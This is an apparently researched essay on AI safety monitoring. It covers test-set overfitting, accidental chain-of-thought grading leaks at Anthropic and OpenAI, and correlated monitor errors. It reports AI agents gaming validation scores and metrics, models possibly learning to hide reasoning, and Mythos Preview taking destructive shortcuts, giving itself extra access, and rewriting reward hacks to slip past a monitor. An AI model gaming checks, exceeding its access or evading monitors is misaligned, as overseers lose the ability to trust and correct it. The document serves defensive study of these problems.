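Suppose a channel estimates how often models misbehave using *n* independent test prompts. If the developer fixes *k* models before seeing any results, the chance that at least one measured rate is wrong by more than ε is at most

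2*k* × *e*^(−2ε²*n*).

The largest error therefore grows roughly as √(ln *k*/*n*). With 10,000 prompts and 100 models, that is about 2 percentage points.

This calculation fails if the developer uses earlier scores to design later models, because those models then depend on the particular prompts in the test. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how bad this can get in a machine-learning competition with hidden yes-or-no answers. A contestant submits many sets of random guesses and keeps those that get slightly more than half the answers right. The contestant then answers each question by majority vote among these sets, which combines their small advantages. The final entry scores well on the leaderboard but does no better than chance on new questions.

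With this attack, the error grows as √(*k*/*n*), or about 10 points for the same 10,000 questions and 100 submissions. Both figures leave out constants, which matter here. An approximate calculation puts the attack's score at about 52% after 100 submissions, compared with about 51% for the best single guess. After 1,000 submissions, the attack scores about 57%, while the best single guess still scores less than 52%.

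An analyst can cause the same problem without trying to cheat. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulates an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 held-out examples and 10,000 possible predictors. The labels were random, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst kept predictors whose correlation with the label was large enough and had the same sign in both datasets, then combined the 500 strongest. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on the held-out data, which was no longer an independent check because the analyst had used it to choose the predictors.

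### Giving away less with each answer

A channel can make its test last longer by telling developers less. Dwork and colleagues propose a method called Thresholdout, which uses a training set that the analyst may examine freely and a held-out set that only the program can read. For each question, the program does the following:

1. It compares the answers from the two sets.
2. If they differ by less than a threshold, which includes some random noise, it returns the answer from the training set.
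3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out answer with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Most answers therefore give almost no information about the held-out examples. The noise limits how much any single example can affect the answers, an idea borrowed from research on privacy. The number of questions can grow exponentially with *n*, as long as the number of large differences grows more slowly than *n*². In the simulation with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% result. When Dwork and colleagues added 20 informative predictors, the analyst could still find a good classifier. These experiments used less noise than the proof requires, so the formal guarantee doesn't cover them.

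A safety channel could work in a similar way. Developers would get one set of test conversations to study, and the channel would keep another set private. It would normally report only that the private results agreed with the public ones. Each large disagreement would use up part of the budget.

Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, gives a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best score, so a contestant can't learn from small differences. Its worst-case error grows as (ln *k*/*n*)^(1/3). The table compares the approximate growth of the three errors for *n* = 10,000, again without constants.

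| Number of models scored | Models fixed in advance | Adaptive, with the Ladder | Adaptive, with every score shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 8% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 9% | 32% |
| 10,000 | 3% | 10% | 100% |

The Ladder's worst-case guarantee is hardly better than an ordinary leaderboard's at 100 models, but much better at 1,000. Its protection also depends on treating everyone who shares information as one contestant. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a contestant holds. If several teams at a company query a monitor separately and then share the results, the channel should count all their queries together.

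Even coarser answers can give a stronger guarantee. Suppose the developer learns from the channel only which of ten candidates scored best, uses this to design the next ten, and repeats the process for 20 rounds. There are then at most 10²⁰ possible final models. By the formula for models fixed in advance, each has at most a 2*e*⁻⁵⁰ chance of scoring more than five points from its true rate on a 10,000-prompt test. Multiplying the two bounds the chance that any of them does so at about 4%. The final score is therefore very likely to be accurate to within five points, as long as the developer learns nothing else about the test.

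Whoever runs a channel can also replace its prompts. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets for a series of evaluations and using each old one only for development after its round. For a safety channel, replacing prompts takes more work than hiding the scores, but it also helps when nobody is sure what developers have already learned.

### How much overfitting happens in practice

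The worst cases assume an analyst who uses every answer in nearly the most harmful way. Ordinary research seems to do much less damage. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* examined more than one hundred competitions on Kaggle, a site where contestants can repeatedly check their scores. It compared the public rankings with the final ones, which were based on separate data used only once, and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

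Studies of long-used image benchmarks reach a similar conclusion. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) describes new test sets that researchers built for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by carefully following the original procedures. Accuracy generally fell on the new sets, but models that did better on the old sets also did better on the new ones. Differences between the old and new images appear to explain most of the fall.

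Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured how much choosing a model by its test score inflates that score. They trained 36,000 models on five image and language tasks. In each run, they tried 30 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and compared the combination that scored best on the test set with the one that scored best on separate validation data. On CIFAR-10, choosing by the test set raised the reported accuracy by only 0.08 to 0.18 percentage points, depending on the type of model. On MRPC, a small language task, it raised accuracy by 1.0 to 1.6 points. The two methods chose the same combination in 48% of the CIFAR-10 runs and 13% of the MRPC runs.

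On three tasks, the models came in the same order under both methods, and on the other two, a single pair of neighbouring models swapped places. This is reassuring for a developer who only wants to know which candidate flatters users least. But if the developer has promised not to release a model that flatters users in more than 1% of answers, an error of one point could determine whether a model is released.

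Fregonara and colleagues chose their settings at random, so they didn't use the results of one trial to design the next. They also measured only a single search, and they note that in practice errors can build up as many groups reuse the same test. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) looked at existing studies of searches for good settings and found such overfitting in about 40% of runs.

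AI research systems could make overfitting to a test more likely, because they can try many more ideas than people can. In Bertran, Roth and Wu's *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), agents based on Claude developed models for eight tasks, in some cases over several hundred attempts. The agents could see their validation scores but not the validation examples. Those scores stayed close to their scores on a separate held-out set.

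Bertran and colleagues then replaced the scores with a single bit saying whether each model had beaten the previous best. The agents did as well as they had with scores, or slightly better, on all eight tasks. A developer may lose little by getting only very coarse results from a channel, at least when the useful improvements are large enough to show up in them.

The result changed when the researchers gave the agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the score by any means. In some tasks, the researchers also used smaller validation sets or added wrong labels to make cheating more rewarding. Of 102 models that set a new best score, 38 did more than 10% better on the validation data than on the held-out data, often because the agents had trained them on the validation examples.

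Bertran and colleagues found a way to detect these false gains. They gave a fresh agent the training data and a description of the winning method, at most 128 tokens long, and asked it to reproduce the result without the validation data. The agent failed for all 38 overfitted models and for 6 of the other 64. A channel could use a similar check when a developer reports a sudden improvement in a monitor's scores. If another team can't reproduce the improvement from a short description of the change, it may depend on details of the test.

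Other work on research agents is less encouraging. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites earlier experiments on a benchmark of machine-learning competitions, in which choosing the final entry by its test score instead of its validation score raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. It attributes the gap to agents gaming the metrics they report and to using the same validation set both to guide the search and to choose the winner. Part of the gap may be luck, however, because choosing by test score favors entries that happened to do well on that test.

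### Why a benchmark may last longer than a monitor

Researchers have suggested several reasons why benchmarks stay reliable despite heavy reuse. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* argues that competing models make similar predictions, so testing another one reveals little new information. Bertran and colleagues find that successful methods can be described in a few dozen tokens, too few to hold much detail about the test. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who check only whether they have clearly beaten their previous best are in effect using the Ladder already.

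Some of these protections should also help a safety monitor, but others may not. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) finds that a test is harder to overfit when each question has many possible answers, or classes. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, while a monitor that only passes or flags a response has two.

A more basic difference is that the benchmark studies can usually rely on their labels, because a picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat when the model changes. But a monitor's labels are its own verdicts. If it can't recognise polite flattery, it will miss it in new conversations too, and a developer who chooses models by its verdicts may end up with one that flatters more politely. The benchmark studies test whether a score on one set of examples matches the score on new examples of the same kind. New prompts, added noise and coarse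 answers help to keep the monitor's score accurate in that sense, as a measure of how often it flags a model, but they don't show how often the monitor is wrong.

To find out whether selection has made the monitor less reliable, someone has to check some of the answers in another way, including answers the monitor passed. The check is most useful on models the developer has selected, because the monitor's miss rate may be higher for them than for the models its makers first tested it on.

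### Which measures to train on

A published reply to MacDermott rejects the idea that developers should always keep a good measure of alignment out of training. It points out that ordinary training objectives already contain many rough indicators of good behaviour, and that training on another one could make aligned models more common. The odds that a model is aligned after it passes a test depend on the odds before the test and the likelihood ratio, and training on a measure can change both.

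In MacDermott's example, holding back the test gives a 50% chance that a passing model is aligned. Suppose training on the test makes it useless, so that every model passes. Training on it is still better if it raises the share of aligned models from 10% to more than 50%. If aligned models are still three times as likely to pass as misaligned ones, the share only has to exceed 25%.

The reply also notes that a developer who can afford only two of MacDermott's attempts has a 33% chance of getting a model that passes. If both fail, the developer may be tempted to release one anyway, so it could be better to use the measure to improve the first attempt. The reply recommends trying good measures on throwaway runs to learn which training ideas to discard before the expensive run. This is sensible if the results carry over from small models to large ones, but it is also adaptive reuse, so the measure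 will need fresh data for the final test.

The reply also suggests that training on a measure early, before a model can game it, might have a lasting effect on the model's values. But rewarding a model for admitting to few mistakes might favour dishonest models over mostly honest ones that still make some. Misaligned models would then pass more often than aligned ones, and rejecting the models that fail would make the outcome worse.

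The reply is right that Bayes' rule doesn't favour keeping every measure out of training. But its argument depends on how much training raises the share of aligned models, and nobody knows this for a real system. A developer who has trained on the only available test can't use that test to find out, because a model that has improved and one that has only learned to pass will get the same result. Training on one measure is therefore much safer when another measure, with different weaknesses, is kept out of training.

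The choice also depends on what the measure captures. Asking permission before deleting a user's files is good behaviour in itself, so training a model to do it is worthwhile even if passing the test then reveals little else. A detector that looks for signs of deception in a chain of thought is useful mainly as evidence of hidden deception. Training against it risks teaching the model to hide those signs, so the case for keeping it out of training is stronger.

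### Selection over many generations

MacDermott's developer starts from scratch after each failure. Most companies build each new model on an earlier one or on its outputs, so the next generation can inherit a fault that the monitor misses. Suppose each new model has a 2% chance of acquiring a fault that the monitor can't detect and that later training doesn't remove. After 20 generations, the current model would have a 33% chance of carrying at least one such fault, even though every generation passed the monitor.

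In this calculation, the monitor only fails to remove the faults. Selection can make the problem much worse if a fault raises the score the monitor gives. For example, a model that hides its mistakes will score well on a monitor that counts visible mistakes. Suppose the developer trains ten candidates in each generation, each with a 2% chance of acquiring such a fault, and always keeps the one with the best score. The chance that at least one of the ten acquires the fault is 18%, and if one does, the developer will choose it. After 20 generations, the chance that the current model has the fault is about 98%.

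Accepting the first candidate above a fixed threshold is safer than choosing the best of ten. If faulty and sound candidates are equally likely to clear the threshold, the risk stays at 33%. A threshold doesn't help much if only faulty candidates can clear it, which may happen when a developer sets a very high threshold for a weak monitor.

These figures illustrate the argument and don't estimate the real risk. Nobody seems to have measured how undetected faults build up in models selected this way. The faults may also fade, as most traits did in Roe and colleagues' experiments without a preference. The good record of public benchmarks is only weak evidence here, because they measure accuracy directly and don't have to detect something a model might conceal.

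Restarting from the original model removed most of the growth in Roe and colleagues' preference experiments. As a similar precaution, a developer could occasionally train a new model from an old starting point, without using outputs from later generations, and compare it with the current one. This would cost much more than testing the current model again, but it could reveal a fault that the monitor has missed for years.

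## How do monitoring signals leak into training by accident?

A developer can decide to keep the chain of thought out of the reward and still train on it by mistake. In April and May 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that graders had been able to read the chain of thought during the training of several released models.

### Anthropic's exposures

Anthropic trains its Claude models in many reinforcement-learning environments, each made up of a task, the tools the model can use and the code that computes the reward. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a technical error in some environments gave the reward code access to the model's chain of thought (CoT) in about 8% of the episodes, or attempts at a task, that trained Claude Mythos Preview. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In some cases the CoT also reached reward models trained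 on people's preferences.

The affected episodes came from three areas: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. Anthropic is unsure whether the error changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but thinks it plausible that the model became somewhat better at keeping secrets or at reasoning without showing it.

*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, reports that this was at least the second independent exposure at the company. It also describes two others. Graders could read the CoT of Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic hadn't decided whether to prevent this. A separate technical error then exposed the CoT in fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic noticed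 that error and disclosed it when it released the model, but a much larger leak had also affected Opus 4.6.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6, from February 2026, said that the company did not train models in ways that would directly encourage their reasoning to look any particular way. The main indirect influence Anthropic knew of was supervised fine-tuning on transcripts from earlier models. Those models had learned from still earlier ones, some of which had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. In April, Anthropic weakened the claim to say that it does not "generally" train models in such ways, and added the 8% error. The February statement may have been correct about Anthropic's policy, but not about what happened in every environment.

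There is little evidence on whether these leaks do harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 reports that, in one test, the model mentioned a secret side task in its reasoning 26% of the time, compared with 74% for its predecessor. Pressure on the CoT could produce such a drop, but so could other changes in training or a general gain in ability. Anthropic also found that Mythos Preview did no worse at maths when a paraphrase replaced its reasoning text. This suggests that the model's wording doesn't carry hidden information that is useful to it, but a model could pass the same test and still leave out whatever a grader would penalise.

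A commenter on Redwood's post wondered whether Claude controls its CoT differently in the three affected areas than in software engineering. Finding a difference would be more informative than finding none, because habits learned in one kind of task can spread to others.

### Why separate environments make this easy

Redwood Research speculates that many groups at Anthropic were building environments in parallel, that any of them could accidentally expose the CoT to the grader, and that nobody was responsible for checking all the environments. If each episode produces one record containing the prompt, the CoT, the model's actions and its final answer, an engineer can expose the CoT just by sending the grader the whole record instead of only the actions and the answer. The mistake is easy to miss because the training run doesn't crash and the rewards look normal.

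With enough environments, at least one will probably expose the CoT to a grader by mistake. In a hypothetical case where a developer has 500 environments, each with an independent 1% chance of exposing the CoT, the chance that at least one does is over 99%. Care by each team therefore isn't enough, and it is safer to remove the CoT in shared code that every record passes through before it reaches any grader. Redwood also expects such errors to become more likely as developers hand more of the work to AI systems, which mainly try to do well in ways that training might check and could easily miss a problem like this one.

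Anthropic was already reviewing its training closely, but it was looking for things the model had done wrong. For Opus 4.6, it sampled several hundred thousand training transcripts and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarise them, then rate each summary for surprising or concerning behaviour. A reader of such summaries has no reason to notice what the grader could see.

Another review came much closer to finding the error. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.5 detailed information about how each environment worked, including the full training code, and asked it to score the environment from 0 to 100 for incentives to seek power. The check failed to run on a small minority of environments, and none of the others scored above 18. Anthropic told Opus 4.5 to examine how each environment computed its reward, but didn't ask whether the reward code could read the CoT. With that question added, the scan might have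 found the error two months before Anthropic disclosed it.

### OpenAI's leak and its evidence

When Redwood criticised Anthropic, it praised OpenAI for apparently keeping optimisation pressure off the CoT. OpenAI then built a system to detect CoT grading automatically, scanned its past training runs, and found that some of its language-model graders had been reading the CoT too. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the grader scored 1.5% of episodes, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. OpenAI had shared a draft of its account with Redwood and revised it in response to the most important criticisms.

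OpenAI argued that the leak had probably done little damage. It compared graders that could read the CoT with graders that couldn't. The two kinds agreed with each other about as often as two graders that both lacked access but had slightly different prompts. Access to the CoT therefore had no easily measured effect on the scores.

The models' monitorability scores also stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and again found no effect on the score, but it didn't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

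OpenAI also graded the CoT on purpose in experiments, to see how much training it takes to change features such as how confident the CoT sounds. The amounts of training it tried did not change the features it measured. In all but one experiment, the pressure on the CoT affected more samples than in any released model.

Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis and judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that news of the leak would otherwise have caused. The evidence makes a large, general loss of monitorability unlikely, because such a loss should have shown up in the scores. It is much weaker evidence against a narrow loss.

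### How a rare effect could escape

The comparison between graders can't detect an effect smaller than their ordinary disagreement. Redwood considers it plausible that two graders without access to the CoT would disagree on 3% of episodes just because their prompts differ. OpenAI's comparison might then fail to notice that access to the CoT changed the verdict in 1% of episodes. Since the affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's episodes, the leak could have changed the reward in

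1.5% × 1% = 0.015%

of all episodes, or about one in 6,700.

Redwood also describes a rarer effect. Suppose that in 0.1% of the affected episodes, the model mentions in its CoT that it has misaligned, power-seeking goals, and the grader lowers the reward only in those episodes. The grader then lowers the reward in 1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015% of all episodes, or about one in 67,000. Redwood's review gives this figure as 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, which is ten times too high but is correct for the 1% case.

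During training, the model could learn to stop mentioning these goals while the rest of its CoT stayed the same. Its monitorability score might barely change, as happened when OpenAI deliberately penalised mentions of three topics. The experiments on confidence don't rule this out either, because training may change some features of a CoT much faster than others. Redwood suggested running similar experiments on whether a model occasionally mentions misaligned motives.

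Such a tiny share of episodes might matter because training runs are so large. Redwood guesses that GPT-5.4 Thinking's reinforcement learning might have involved ten trillion tokens. If so, the effect would have affected about 150 million of them, or 15,000 episodes at 10,000 tokens each. In the spillover experiment described earlier, 10,000 attempts were enough to change what a small model wrote in its CoT. The comparison is rough because both the run's size and the episode length are guesses, and the small model received a penalty for a much more common behaviour.

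Redwood argues that even 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ of the run might be more reinforcement learning than almost any published study has used to measure how quickly training damages monitorability. With the corrected product, the rare effect would involve only a tenth of that fraction, so the argument is weaker for this case. OpenAI treats the real amount of training as commercially sensitive, so outsiders can't check.

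A more useful measurement would be the average difference between the rewards given with and without access to the CoT, divided by the standard deviation of all the rewards. Redwood estimates that if this ratio is 1/10,000, training on *N* episodes should change the CoT about as much as training on *N*/10,000 episodes in which the reward depends only on the CoT. This would hold for a simple training method that takes very small steps. Redwood knows of no strong evidence against the estimate, but hasn't shown that it holds for the methods companies use.

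Redwood estimates a roughly 3% chance that the leak made the models suppress mentions of power-seeking goals or of something similarly concerning. Even then, it expects a model's CoT would probably reveal an actual attempt to cause damage. The greater loss would be the early evidence that something was wrong with the model's goals. Other models trained on that model's outputs could also inherit the problem.

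OpenAI staff told Redwood that they thought the rare scenario was unlikely but couldn't share their reasons. Those reasons may have been good, since people or models searching the transcripts for anomalies might well have noticed if even one in a thousand affected episodes mentioned such goals. Redwood thought OpenAI's case would be very reasonable if the unanswered questions had reassuring answers, but not at all convincing if the company had reported its results selectively. Publishing more transcripts or measurements would help readers judge which is more likely.

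### Testing for a leak

The most direct test is to look at what each grader receives. A program can search every input for text from the CoT, either during training or afterwards, as OpenAI's detector did with past runs. A person can also read a random sample of inputs, though rarer exposure requires a larger sample.

| Share of episodes exposed | Chance that 100 random episodes include one | Episodes needed for a 95% chance |
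|---|---|---|
| 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1.5% | 78% | 199 |
| 0.01% | 1% | About 30,000 |

The rows correspond to the larger Anthropic leak, GPT-5.4 Thinking's share and the upper limit for Anthropic's smaller leak. Redwood Research estimates that one person should have been able to notice the 8% leak in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 with a few hours of work. It thinks a couple of person-weeks would have been enough to build a process that caught faulty environments fairly reliably before Anthropic used them.

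The sample has to come from the grader's real inputs, because a transcript cleaned up for human readers may not show what the grader received. The person reading the sample also has to be told that the CoT shouldn't be there, or they could read all 100 inputs and pass every one.

Sampling by environment can require far fewer readings than sampling episodes at random. Suppose there are 1,000 environments and a fault in one of them exposes the CoT in every episode it produces. Reading one input from each environment will find the fault, even if the faulty environment supplies only 0.01% of all episodes. This takes 1,000 readings instead of 30,000. It can still miss a fault that appears in only some of an environment's episodes, for example when a long answer triggers a second grader.

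Sampling can also focus on the end of training. Redwood suggests giving this period extra attention, since episodes there may have more influence on the finished model. If the exposed 0.01% of episodes all fell within the last 1% of training, they would make up 1% of the episodes in that period, and reading about 300 of that period's episodes would give a 95% chance of finding at least one exposed episode.

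These calculations require a representative set of episodes from training, which a developer may not have before the first run. The developer may then have to test the environments one by one. If they find a leak only after training, it is too late to keep it out of that model, but they can still fix it before training the next one.

Redwood's other test can run automatically on a large scale. The developer takes random finished episodes, changes the CoT but not the prompt, actions or final answer, and has the grader score them again. The change shouldn't affect the score if the grader can't read the CoT. If the grader is an ordinary program that always gives the same score to the same input, a single changed score shows a leak. A language model's scores can vary even when the input is the same, so the developer first has to score unchanged episodes several times to measure that variation.

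This test can catch leaks that a text search misses, such as when another model summarises the CoT for the grader, but it is less sensitive to weak effects. Suppose access to the CoT lowers the score by one point out of ten in 1% of episodes, while the grader's scores for the same input vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point. The average effect is then 0.01 points, and detecting it with 80% power would take about 157,000 pairs of scores. A search of the inputs could find the same leak in a single exposed episode.

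Random changes to the CoT are also unlikely to produce the rare statements in Redwood's scenario. A developer could instead insert a sentence in which the model admits to cheating or to wanting power, and see whether the score falls. If the grader strongly penalizes such statements, a few dozen episodes should be enough to detect the effect. This would directly test the most worrying part of the scenario, but it wouldn't show how often the model had made such statements during training.

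### What graders may read now

OpenAI (2026) said in a post on X on 8 May that it was improving its real-time detection of CoT grading, its safeguards against accidental grading, its stress tests of monitorability, and the internal guidance and checks meant to catch such problems before release. Real-time detection is the most important change, because the scan that found the leak examined runs that had already finished.

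Anthropic says it doesn't train against monitors that read the CoT or the model's activations, with two exceptions for Mythos Preview. One was the 8% error. In the other, filters with access to the CoT helped select some of the fine-tuning data from earlier models' transcripts.

A filter like this can teach a model to conceal cheating even though it gives no reward. Suppose 100 of 1,000 transcripts contain cheating, and the model admits it in the CoT in 90 of them. Removing those 90 leaves 910 transcripts, 10 of which contain cheating that the CoT doesn't mention. The next model is trained on much less cheating, but on no examples of admitting it. Whether the filter helps overall depends on how much the developer relies on the CoT to find the remaining cases.

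Anthropic also says it doesn't directly train against its training monitors, its alignment audits or the monitors it uses after deployment. It does use their findings, and it tries to limit how much they shape the model by keeping three sets of data apart:

- The monitors and audits serve as a final test, and developers don't tune fixes against them.
- When one of them reveals a problem, staff build a simple evaluation that reproduces it, and use that to compare possible fixes.
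- The data used to train the fix come from a third source, different from both.

During early internal use of Mythos Preview, staff saw the model take destructive shortcuts and give itself more access than it should have. Anthropic added training environments that penalised this behaviour, but deliberately made them unlike its evaluations and didn't adjust them in response to evaluation results. The environments gave no reward for completing the task, so the model couldn't get more reward by misbehaving covertly. Anthropic has left some other problems alone, including unwanted whistleblowing, because it hasn't investigated their causes thoroughly enough to design a fix it trusts.

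Keeping these readings apart from training matters because a model can use a monitor's explanations to evade it. Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to rewrite transcripts of reward hacks that its training monitor reliably caught. After one rewrite, the monitor still flagged every hack often enough to count as a severe issue. When the model had up to 50 attempts and could read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks fell below that threshold. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically harsh because it doesn't train its models against the monitor. That is reasonable as long as the monitor stays separate from training, but Anthropic also meant to keep the CoT away from its reward code and accidentally exposed it.

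Anthropic has promised to review a representative sample of its post-training data and rewards for serious conflicts with its constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. The review covers problems that Claude can detect, and the company will describe the process in its risk reports. Such a sample could also help find leaks, but only if reviewers check what each grader can read, because a reward can be consistent with the constitution even when the grader that gave it has seen the CoT.

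Even a perfect ban on CoT grading would leave other influences on monitorability. Redwood Research thinks fine-tuning on earlier models' outputs, or spillover from grading the visible answer, may well affect monitorability more than OpenAI's small leak did, so it warns activists and company staff against focusing too much on this one mistake. A commenter added that fine-tuning on CoTs could teach a model that its reasoning should look nice, even if the CoTs came from a model that was easy to monitor. Fixing a leak in the reward code also doesn't change the transcripts that affected models have already written. A developer that reuses these transcripts needs a record of which models had the leak, and should test whether leaving out those models' CoTs changes what the next model reveals.

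## How far do separate monitors make separate mistakes?

If training has made one monitor unreliable, a developer can use another. The second monitor helps less the more often it misses the same cases as the first.

### The cost of shared mistakes

Suppose each of two monitors misses 10% of bad answers. If their misses are independent, they both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. More generally, if each monitor has a miss rate of *p* and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the chance that both miss a bad answer is

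*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

The *p*² term is the chance that both monitors miss a bad answer if their misses are independent, and the other term is the covariance between their misses. At ρ = 0.5, 1% + 4.5% = 5.5% of bad answers get past both monitors. The second monitor therefore catches less than half of the bad answers that the first one misses, whereas an independent monitor would catch nine-tenths of them.

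Correlated mistakes also weaken the tests developers use to choose between models. In MacDermott's example, 10% of models are aligned and a test is right 90% of the time, so half of the models that pass are aligned. The table shows what happens if the developer adds a second test of the same quality and accepts only models that pass both.

| Correlation between the tests' errors | Misaligned models that pass both tests | Share of accepted models that are aligned |
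|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 63% |
| 0.75 | 7.75% | 56% |
| 1 | 10% | 50% |

Adding more monitors may not help much. Suppose each monitor misses 10% of bad answers. On a random half of the bad answers, all the monitors give the same verdict, and on the other half they err independently. The errors of any two monitors then have a correlation of 0.5. With three monitors, 5.05% of bad answers would get past all of them, and with a hundred, 5% still would.

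Shared mistakes do have one advantage, which is fewer false alarms. If a person reviews every answer that either monitor flags, two independent monitors with false-alarm rates of 5% each will send 9.75% of good answers for review. If their false alarms have a correlation of 0.5, they will send 7.4%.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Software engineers faced this problem decades before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification, and a computer runs every version and takes a majority vote. The method works best if the versions fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986).

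Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million random tests. Six versions never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as would be expected if versions failed independently. On two of the tests, eight versions failed at once.

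Algirdas Avižienis, who developed N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, objected with his colleagues that the experiment hadn't followed the method's strict development rules. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only the assumption of independence and had never called the method useless. The objection is a good reason not to judge the whole method by this experiment, but it doesn't show that separate teams fail independently. A vote among versions can still be worthwhile when their failures are correlated.

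Teams can share failures without ever talking to each other, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had set out the mathematics in 1985, and it applies equally to monitors. Let θ be the chance that a monitor of a given kind misses a particular bad answer. Two monitors of this kind, built separately, both miss it with probability θ², and the average of θ² over all bad answers is

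*p*² + the variance of θ.

Suppose one in five bad answers is hard to catch, and each monitor misses 46% of the hard ones and 1% of the rest. Each monitor then misses 10% of all bad answers, and both miss 4.2%, so their misses have a correlation of 0.36.

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the argument in 1989 to versions built by different methods. The chance of a joint miss is then the product of the two miss rates plus the covariance between the θ values of the two methods. The covariance is negative if the cases that are hard for one method are easy for the other. Suppose one kind of monitor misses 19% of flattering answers and 1% of answers that cut corners, and another kind does the reverse. If the two faults are equally common, each monitor misses 10% of the faulty answers, but both miss the same answer in 0.19% of cases, compared with the 1% expected if their misses were independent.

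### How often language models err together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured shared errors on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, Stanford's Helm (71 models) and one run by Hugging Face (349 models). When two models were both wrong on a Helm question, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

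Models from the same developer agreed more, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on the Hugging Face leaderboard. Sharing a base architecture added another 8 points on the Hugging Face leaderboard. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different developers. On Helm, a regression predicts 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different developers, and 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate. Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between the models.

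Some of this agreement may have harmless causes. Certain wrong answers seem plausible to almost any reader, so models would agree on them more often than if they chose at random. The answer key may also contain mistakes, and two accurate models will often both be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer.

These percentages also can't serve as ρ in the formula for joint misses. They measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Two monitors that can only pass or flag an answer will always agree when both are wrong, so the relevant measure for them is how often both are wrong on the same case.

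Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure that takes this into account. Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA) is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the average probability that the two models give the same answer. Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. For example, two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree 65% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 80% of the time, their CAPA is about 0.42. For two monitors that only pass or flag and have the same overall error rate, CAPA equals the correlation between their errors.

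Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase, so both groups found the same trend using different measures. This trend is unwelcome for monitoring because developers want capable monitors, and more capable models share more mistakes.

A developer's name is only a rough guide to which models will fail together, and Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better one in the models' writing. They collected 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, and used a file compressor to compare them. If *C* is the length of a text after compression, the distance between texts *x* and *y* is

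[*C*(*xy*) − the smaller of *C*(*x*) and *C*(*y*)] ÷ the larger of *C*(*x*) and *C*(*y*).

The distance is small when the texts share patterns, because the compressor can use one text to shorten the other. Tieman and Markou repeated the comparison with the bytes of each text shuffled, then removed the part of the distance that the shuffled texts could explain. The remainder reflects the order in which the models use characters, after accounting for how often they use each one.

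They then gave the same models ten benchmarks and measured how often each pair made the same mistake, after correcting for chance. This score fell from 0.167 among the pairs with the most similar sequences to 0.086 among those with the least similar. Differences in the meaning of the answers alone predicted almost nothing, since the pairs with the most and least similar meanings scored 0.141 and 0.139. After controlling for meaning and the models' abilities, the rank correlation between sequence distance and joint failure was −0.216, and it was negative on all ten benchmarks.

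The result is useful because an outsider can calculate the distance without seeing a model's weights or knowing how its developer trained it. But a correlation of −0.216 accounts for only about 5% of the remaining variation in rank, and even the least similar pairs still failed together more often than they would by chance. Tieman and Markou compared existing pairs and didn't test whether choosing distant models produces a better panel of monitors.

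### Judges that favour answers like their own

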